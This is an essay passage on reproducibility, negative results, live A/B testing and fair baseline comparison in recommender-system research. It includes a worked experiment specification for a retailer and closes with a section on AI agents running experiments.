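RecSys has experimented the longest, with a reproducibility track that began with two papers in 2020 and reached 22 in 2025. Most of the growth came after the organizers began to accept datasets, software and surveys, and 13 of the 22 papers in 2025 did not center on reproducing earlier work. Authors may therefore fill a new category with whatever is easiest to write. For 2026 the organizers narrowed the track back to reproductions and resources. A reproduction must now offer a new insight, and authors must document their hardware.

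A similar thing happened at the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which students and others repeat published experiments. MLRC (2023) found that participants tended to pick papers whose experiments run on a single GPU, and that several teams often repeated the same paper. Results that need the most computing power, which are the hardest for a company to check, therefore got the least attention.

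In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), Florian Karl and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits make a general case for publishing negative results. They list earlier efforts to do so, several of which faded. A journal for negative results in language technology saw little activity in recent years, and nobody followed up a 2011 special issue. The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", however, was still running in 2023.

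The main objection to negative results is that the method may have failed because of a bug or poor tuning. Karl and colleagues rightly answer that a success may also come from lucky settings. Still, a negative result needs an especially thorough account of its tuning, because a failure rules out only the settings tried, whereas one properly checked success shows that a method can work.

The most promising suggestion is to review a paper in two stages. Authors would first submit the idea and experimental plan without results, and reviewers would judge those. The results would follow in a final version. This would prevent reviewers from favoring a plan because it produced good results. However, it would require two rounds of work from people who are already overloaded, and a related practice, registering a study before running it, has not caught on in machine learning.

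Reports on systems in use also need places to be published. KDD, a large data-mining conference, has long had a separate track for applied work. Balagopalan and colleagues want reports written years after a system's launch, and rewards for teams that shut down a harmful system. But separate tracks alone won't change careers. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) argue in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* that hiring, teaching and reviewing all hold back applied work.

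### Live trials and failed tests

*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) states that academics' lack of access to real users and platforms slows technological progress. A company could give academics some access by running their models on a small share of its traffic. The researchers would submit a program, and the company would check that it is safe and fast enough and release only summary results.

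A large online shop has enough traffic to test outside models. OTTO's two-week test of offline metrics showed each of its five groups about 5.3 million recommendations. Detecting a 1% relative improvement on a 5% click rate takes 3 million or so, though repeated views by the same people raise the number needed somewhat. A test of that size could therefore compare four outside models with the current one in two weeks. The main expense is engineering, because someone has to connect each model to live data and switch it off if it causes problems. The company also risks losing sales by using a method that nobody there chose. A program open only to a few well-known universities would widen the gap between their researchers and other academics.

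Data from randomly shown items are an easier substitute for tests on a live system. Kuaishou's KuaiRand dataset, from 2022, includes videos that the platform showed to users at random. Researchers can apply inverse propensity scoring to such records to evaluate a different system without changing the live one. To collect the records, the platform has to show some users worse videos for a while. Researchers also can't use them to learn how users' habits would change under the new system over several months.

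Companies could also publish their failed A/B tests. Karl and colleagues similarly propose that competition winners describe what they tried without success, and the organizers of a 2022 contest on recognizing wild animals encouraged this. This is a small burden for them, because they have already won. Likewise, a company about to publish a paper on a successful launch could add a page on the versions it rejected. It could wait a year before publishing to protect its competitive position.

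Such a page would have to give the size of each test, because a failed test often proves less than it seems to. Suppose a shop with a 5% click rate shows each version a million times. The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000,000) = 0.06 percentage points

That is 1.2% of the click rate. A measured result of zero would still be compatible with a gain of 1%, several times the gain from Netflix's new homepage model. A list of failures without margins of error could lead researchers to abandon good ideas.

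### A one-page specification for a retailer

A researcher could apply several of these measures by writing a single page before starting an experiment. The example below is for a paper on a cheaper way for an online shop to update its model. The numbers are invented, but a real shop could replace them with its own in an afternoon.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Predict whether a product view leads to a click, and to an order within seven days |
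| Data kept | All records from the last 52 weeks; the shop deletes older ones |
| Label delay | None for clicks, seven days for orders |
| Update interval | Every Monday, with one day for training and checks |
| Compute budget | 8 GPU-hours per week for every method |
| Tuning budget | 160 GPU-hours per method, all spent on the eight weeks before the test |
| Baseline 1 | Retraining from scratch every four weeks, with 32 GPU-hours per run |
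| Baseline 2 | Weekly warm start with uniform replay from all stored data |
| Baseline 3 | The starting model, never updated |
| Test | The next 24 weeks in order, including Christmas; three runs per method |
| Scores | Log loss on orders, as an average and for the worst week; GPU-hours used |
| Release check | Loss on the newest fully labeled day, which stays out of training, at most 1% above the live model's |
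| Rollback rule | Return to the previous version if click loss over 24 hours is more than 2% worse than that version's on the same views |

According to the earlier formula for the best retraining interval, weekly retraining would suit a company where each retrain costs $200 and staleness adds $8 a day.

When training starts on a Monday, the newest views with final order labels are seven days old. The release check uses the most recent day of these views, so the training data end eight days back. The model goes live a day later and serves for a week, so its newest order data are nine days old when it starts and 16 days old when the next version replaces it. A test that let the model learn from yesterday's orders would reward fast adaptation that the shop can't use.

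A random split would be worse, and so would another common procedure, holding back each user's last action for the test. People stop using a shop at different times, so one user's test action may come months before another user's training data end. For this reason, *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) recommends one cutoff date for all users.

The first two baselines, uniform replay and a full retrain every four weeks, each get 192 GPU-hours over 24 weeks, the same as the new method. Uniform replay uses them for 24 small updates, and full retraining uses them for six runs. If the new method beats uniform replay but loses to full retraining, the shop has no reason to adopt it. Comparison with the unchanged model shows whether updating improved results at all.

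The rollback rule also tests whether a method can restore its full state, which papers leave out. A method that keeps extra state, such as a measure of each weight's importance, has to restore it together with the weights. Otherwise the next update starts from a mixture of two versions. The shop must therefore keep a few complete copies of the weights and extra state, which Renate was designed to save.

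The whole experiment is affordable. Each of the three methods needs three runs of 192 GPU-hours and another 160 GPU-hours for tuning, and the starting model needs 32, for a total of 2,240 GPU-hours. That is about $6,700 at $3 an hour, or 23 days on the four GPUs a typical academic has.

Getting the data is the harder part. The test needs 84 weeks of records, plus another week for the last labels to arrive, which is about twice what Yambda covers. A researcher would have to shorten the window or find a shop willing to share its records. Nobody else could check a result based on private data, so the paper should repeat the test on a public log, even a shorter one. A bank would need a different test specification.

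### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now write the code for a baseline, start the runs and collect the scores. This removes much of the staff time a fair comparison used to take, though the comparison specified above would still need 2,240 GPU-hours. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents have led to stronger baselines in published papers or mainly to more papers.

There is some evidence that AI agents can do the careful work. OpenAI's agents helped find many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, although human engineers found more. Tuning a baseline is easier to automate, because the score shows immediately whether a change helped. Xin's study of weight decay, which removed most of a published gain, needed only one modest GPU, so an agent could repeat that kind of check for many papers with little compute.

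The signs of strain on reviewers are at least as clear. Wagstaff, who helped organize the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a page reporting that the organizers found many duplicate and near-duplicate submissions, and some pairs of papers that could not both be true. The summary there does not attribute these papers to AI, and people could produce them before AI agents existed. But an agent that can tune a baseline overnight can also write up five variants of the same idea.

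How researchers use easier experimentation probably depends on what venues demand. If a paper needs only a new method and a higher score, easier experimentation will produce more of both. A venue could instead require the same tuning budget for every method and ask for complete logs. Until recently, authors could reply that they had no time for this, but that excuse is now weak for experiments that fit on a few GPUs. For those experiments, reviewers could also have an agent rerun the main baseline before they accept the paper.
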